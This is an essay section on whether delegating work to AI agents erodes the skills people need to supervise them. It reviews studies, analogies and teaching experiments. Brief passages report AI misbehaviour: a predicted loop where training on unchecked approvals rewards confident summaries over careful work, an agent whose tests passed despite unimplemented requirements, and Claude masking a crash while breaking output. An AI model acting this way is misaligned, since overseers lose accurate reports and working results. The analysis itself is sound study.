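Forcing users to think through every decision would waste a lot of time, and experienced users would look for ways around it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision. A teacher could also turn on a learning mode for a whole course, as the researchers in Turkey did when they assigned classes to the tutor. That worked while students practised with the tutor provided, but a student at home can use an ordinary chatbot instead.

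Outside the classroom, a company could turn on a learning mode by default for a random half of its new users and let anyone turn it off. Usage records would show how many kept it on. The company could later test people from both halves without AI help, including those who had turned the mode off, to see whether the default improved their unassisted performance.

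## Whether the lost skills matter, and what new ones replace them

Losing the ability to write a script by hand is a problem only for someone who still needs it. People who worry about delegation argue that users need this ability to supervise their agents. Others think that users now need different skills, such as specifying and judging work, and that programmers have been through similar changes before.

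### The argument that delegation undermines supervision

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most direct recent case for concern, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's to AI agents and runs roughly like this:

1. Agents make errors, so people must be able to catch and repair them.
2. Catching and repairing errors takes skill in the underlying work.
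3. People who delegate that work lose the skill or never gain it.
4. So the more people delegate, the less able they are to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train agents partly on what users approve. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour confident summaries over careful work. This is plausible but still a prediction.

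### Whether people have to catch the errors

Software already does some of this checking better than people, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did with dangerous commands. A computer can also run a thousand tests while a person reads one function.

But a test can only compare the work with somebody's idea of what it should do. If the researcher never mentions that one station writes the day before the month, an agent that misreads the dates will probably build the same mistake into its tests. Automated checks can catch some of these errors, since a second agent might notice a freezing day in June. When the data contain no such clue, someone has to know how that station writes its dates.

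That knowledge is about the station rather than Python, though. If the errors that remain after automated checks are mainly in how people state the goal, then forgetting how to program matters less and losing touch with the data matters more. Delegation can cause that loss too, because a researcher who uses an agent may never open her spreadsheets.

Better agents also make fewer errors, which could outweigh a decline in their users' skill. In the earlier notation, the user misses an error in p × (1 − d) of jobs. Suppose an agent gets 5% of jobs wrong and the researcher catches 40% of those errors, so she misses an error in 3% of jobs. If a later agent gets only 1% of jobs wrong, she misses an error in just 0.9% of jobs, even if she now catches only 10% of the errors.

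The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows that supervision can get worse while outcomes improve. The researcher would be worse off if she delegated more than about three times as many jobs, or jobs where mistakes do much more harm. People may well do both as agents improve. The calculation also leaves out the work of fixing mistakes, which can take longer if nobody remembers how the original work is done.

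Mitchell and colleagues reply to a related claim, that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. They say the claim relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated, and that safety rules such as the EU's AI Act currently depend on human oversight. This is a good reason to protect supervisors' skills today, but it is less helpful to a student choosing what to study for a forty-year career.

### Whether supervisors need the skill they supervise

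People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A homeowner who doesn't know how to build a roof can tell when hers is leaking, but she probably can't tell whether it will leak in five years.

Balepur and colleagues found that novices using an agent built games as good as the experts' but understood the code less well. In Anthropic's records of sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject of the task matters more than a background in coding.

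That seems right for getting a program that appears to work. But "verified success" can include programs with silent defects, where programming skill would be most useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers caught more of these defects, though skill made no difference to how well they judged AI-written assertions.

### Whether people can relearn a skill when they need it

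Critics of this concern also doubt that the losses are large or lasting, and expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also cite self-reports and the ChatGPT essay experiment, but neither shows a lasting loss of ability.

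A more serious objection is that people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. A developer with ten years' experience might need a few days to get back into a programming language, and relearning for a few days every several years takes much less time than practicing constantly.

Relearning a lost skill when it is needed works if the user knows she needs it and has time to do it. If a defect causes no visible failure, she won't know she needs the skill. Relearning is also possible only for people who learned the skill once, which raises the question of where future experts will come from.

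*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that the tasks people are most likely to hand to agents are also the ones that give junior staff experience. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, says most of his judgment came from thousands of small repetitions, such as debugging failures and reviewing other people's code. He warns that developers three years into their careers may now receive plausible code faster than they learn to judge it.

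A single company has limited reason to solve this problem, since the people it trains may leave. Each company can save money by hiring people others have trained, until too few companies are training anyone.

### The argument that skill moves up a level

Grady Booch, who co-created the Unified Modeling Language for diagramming software designs, takes the optimistic view. In *The third golden age of software engineering*, a 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, he compares AI coding tools to early compilers, which translated programming languages into machine instructions. Developers feared for their jobs then too, and the profession moved on to larger problems.

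In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code build a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a correct version of itself from the same specification. He argues that developers should keep and improve the specification, because an agent can regenerate the code whenever they need it. The valuable skills would then be deciding what to build, dividing it into parts, describing each part precisely and judging the result.

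The two sides agree more than they seem to. Osmani tells junior developers to practise specifying, steering and verifying, and Booch thinks deep foundations become more important as the field speeds up. They leave open whether people can become good at the higher-level work without first doing a lot of the lower-level work.

### How far the compiler comparison goes

Most programmers today never read the machine instructions that their compilers produce, and many couldn't. This does little harm, because a few specialists maintain the compilers and everyone else can rely on them. Reading machine instructions was once an essential skill, but most programmers were able to give it up safely.

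Programmers can rely on a compiler because it preserves the meaning of their code. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that AI models offer no such guarantee. It describes a user whose copy of a plagiarism detector had crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the tool now produced empty output. The real cause was two files in the user's project whose names differed only in capitalisation, which caused a conflict in the Mac's file system.

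Trail of Bits' other example is weaker. Three models translated a C function, which adds one to a number, into Python, and none flagged that the languages treat very large numbers differently. But C leaves the result undefined when the number gets too large, so the Python version matches the original wherever the original's result is defined. The example shows only that the programmer may have wanted behavior the code didn't specify.

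Trail of Bits also emphasises that a model may give different answers to the same request. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* counters that a coding agent built on a perfectly repeatable model would still have all the usual issues. This seems correct, since an agent that always reads 03/04 as 4 March is repeatable but will still get the table wrong if the date means 3 April.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what it would take to make the comparison hold. In their programming language, a person writes only a specification. To get the largest number in a list, for example, she states that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. An AI model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a conventional program checks the proof. The model must also prove that the specification leaves it no choice about the output:

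∀x, a, b: pre(x) ∧ q(x, a) ∧ q(x, b) ⇒ a = b

Here pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, a) means that the specification accepts a as the output for x. If two different outputs are acceptable for the same input, the system rejects the specification as ambiguous. Another proof must show that at least one acceptable output exists, which exposes contradictions.

A rule like this could have helped with the temperature data. A specification that required consistent dates without stating each station's format would allow the same date to be read as either 3 April or 4 March, so the system would reject it and the researcher would have to choose. If she wrongly chose month first for every station, every proof would succeed and the dates would still be wrong. Henniger and colleagues accept that specifications can contain bugs, but expect shorter specifications and early detection of contradictions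 to reduce them.

Even if Djinnlang works well on large programs, its users need considerable skill, because they have to state exactly what they want in a formal language. Henniger and colleagues admit that its familiar-looking syntax can mislead programmers. Most people give their agents a few sentences of English, so the compiler comparison fails when the agent has to guess what they meant.

### How far the calculator comparison goes

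Calculators are a better comparison for learning, because people worried that children who used them would never learn arithmetic. The education magazine Tes describes a review of international research on mathematics teaching, which found that calculators don't generally harm arithmetic skills and can improve them when they are part of the teaching. But the review advised against daily use in primary school. The reassuring results come from schools that kept teaching arithmetic, so they don't show that people can skip learning the lower-level skills.

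A calculator's user also has to decide what to add or divide, whereas an agent can make that decision for her. And a working calculator is almost never wrong, so she loses little by trusting it. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, secretly programmed an onscreen calculator to add 15% to some answers, then recorded whether college students became suspicious, overrode an answer or rechecked it. They call the study a demonstration of uncritical calculator use. It could be harmful to place the same trust in an agent that makes plausible mistakes.

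### Who is good at directing agents

If directing agents were a separate skill, traditional programming ability would poorly predict it. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested this with 100 university students in Zurich. The students explored small web applications, then told an agent how to copy or extend them. They never saw any code, so they couldn't gain an advantage by reading or editing it. A grader scored the finished applications without knowing whose they were.

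The students also took a 12-question computer science test and a reasoning test, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with success at directing the agent | After adjusting for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | n/a |
| Essay grade | 0.29 | 0.19 (not significant) |
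| How often they used language models | −0.26 | n/a |

A correlation of 0.39 is moderate. If scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of the students who were above average in computer science would also be above average at directing the agent, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. So traditional knowledge helps predict who will do well but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The quality of students' prompts correlated more strongly with success (0.48), which supports the view that specifying is an important skill. Better essay writers tended to write better prompts. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break problems down, or give them a more precise vocabulary. That would explain why computer science helped even when the code was hidden.

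The study can't show that learning to program made anyone better at directing agents, because students who like computer science may also be more careful or persistent. All the students had taken an introductory course, so the study provides no evidence about complete beginners. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may need less precise instructions.

Students who used language models more frequently did worse. Heavy use might weaken the ability to explain things, or people who find explaining hard might use AI more. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is tentative, but it doesn't support the idea that people learn to direct AI well just by using it a lot.

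### Whether students do the higher-level work

The optimistic argument also assumes that people will write the specifications themselves. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a Brazilian university course in which 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application with agents. The students had to write a specification for each part before its code, so that they would stay in control.

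Agents wrote at least 69% of the 277 specifications, and students said they had handwritten only three. One prompt read simply "you can write the spec". Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 55% said they couldn't modify the code without the agent, and only 36% believed they could assess whether generated code was correct. One respondent reported that the tests kept passing even though the agent hadn't implemented some of the requirements.

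On average, students credited themselves with half the ideas and a fifth of the code. Students who had saved more changes to the project than their partners felt more ownership of the code but didn't report knowing it significantly better. Directing an agent can apparently make people feel responsible for a program without teaching them how it works.

The assignment pushed students hard in this direction by requiring 100,000 lines of code, far more than a pair could read in a week. The three teams that reached the target did so by adding filler code that their applications never used. A smaller project might have produced much better habits. But employers also set deadlines, and when an agent can write the specification as easily as the code, people in a hurry may delegate both.

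### Attempts to teach supervision

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) proposes teaching supervision as part of ordinary engineering. Students would have to explain what an agent was supposed to change, justify its permissions, interpret the test results and plan how to recover from a mistake. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) describes a course that does some of this by having students decide whether to adopt each change, override it or record that they couldn't verify it. The paper appeared before the course ended and doesn't report whether students became better supervisors.

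*AgentForge* (Fang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports results for a training system that divides bug repair into four jobs: planning the fix, writing it, reviewing it and judging the test evidence. The student does one job while AI agents do the others, then moves on to another. Thirty-seven students from an advanced software engineering course tried the system during a class.

Afterwards, participants said they understood the repair process better and felt more prepared to take part in it. Their ratings of their ability to instruct agents and verify the output also rose, but not significantly. On a knowledge test, they answered 83% of the questions correctly overall and did well on the purpose of each job. Only 20% correctly interpreted test evidence, which is one of a supervisor's main tasks.

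The system also had an AI coach that would draft a student's response. Students submitted 130 responses after asking the coach for help, and 85% of those were exact copies of its draft. In those cases, students delegated the supervision they were meant to be practising. The unedited drafts scored 95 out of 100 on the researchers' scale, compared with 58 for responses that students wrote without the coach.

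Fang and colleagues had no comparison group and gave the knowledge test only once, so the test can't show how much anyone learned. One class session is also very little training. The study is more useful as a warning that a course on supervising AI, like any other course, can fail if AI can do the exercises.

In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants chose better checks after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. This is the most promising sign that people can learn to supervise. The experiment did not randomly assign anyone to go without that feedback, but a follow-up study could easily do so and test participants again a month later to see whether the improvement lasts.

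### Novices, experts and people who never wanted the skill

The argument for concern is strongest for novices who want to become experts. They may never develop the skill they'll later need to supervise agents, and the Trio experiment shows that even one session with AI can reduce what they learn. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that companies deliberately route some tasks to junior staff, with an agent giving them templates at first and withdrawing its help as they improve. This would slow companies down somewhat, and someone would have to judge when each junior is ready.

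Experts already have a skill they can maintain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest working regularly without AI, rotating between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planting known errors in agents' output to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to evaluate staff. For an expert whose skill fades slowly and comes back quickly, an occasional unassisted test may be enough to show whether she needs more practice.

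Many other people never wanted to program. A lawyer who has an agent build a tool to flag missing clauses in contracts has no programming skill to lose, and she can now make something she would once have had to pay for or do without. She can check the tool by reading some of the contracts herself. But if she stops reading contracts altogether, she may lose the skill she needs to notice when the tool has missed a clause.
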